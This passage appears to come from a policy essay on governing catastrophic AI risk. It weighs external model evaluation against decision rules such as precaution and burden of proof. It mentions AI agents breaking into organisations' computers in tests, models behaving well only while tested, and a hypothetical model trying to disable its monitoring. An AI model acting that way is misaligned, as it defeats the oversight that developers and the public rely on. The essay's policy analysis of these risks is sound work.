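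Somebody has to decide whether to act on belief or plausibility, because the two can lead to opposite decisions. An expert who says 0.01 per cent might hold the view [0.000001, 0.009999, 0.99]. If the government acts on her belief, outside evaluation costs $25 million per life saved, which is too much to justify the policy, but if it acts on the plausibility, the cost is about $25, which easily justifies it.

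Outside evaluation meets the legitimacy rule because officials can defend it without mentioning extinction. AI agents have already broken into real organisations' computers during tests, and a company required to show an outsider its test arrangements might have found the weakness beforehand. The policy is also fairly cheap, and the results could narrow the dispute about the risk. It could fail if models behave well only during tests, because a pass would then give false reassurance. An analyst using robust decision-making would therefore pair it with continued monitoring after release.

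The rules diverge again if the evaluators report, for example, that a model tried to switch off its monitoring in two of a hundred tests. Under strong precaution, the company must stop. If the developer bears the burden of proof, it can't release the model until it has explained the result and fixed the cause. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, officials who want to block the release must first show the public why two attempts in a hundred tests matter. If the law only requires testing, whoever is in office when the report arrives decides how to respond. Legislators could instead list the findings that would block a release before anyone knows whose product they would affect.
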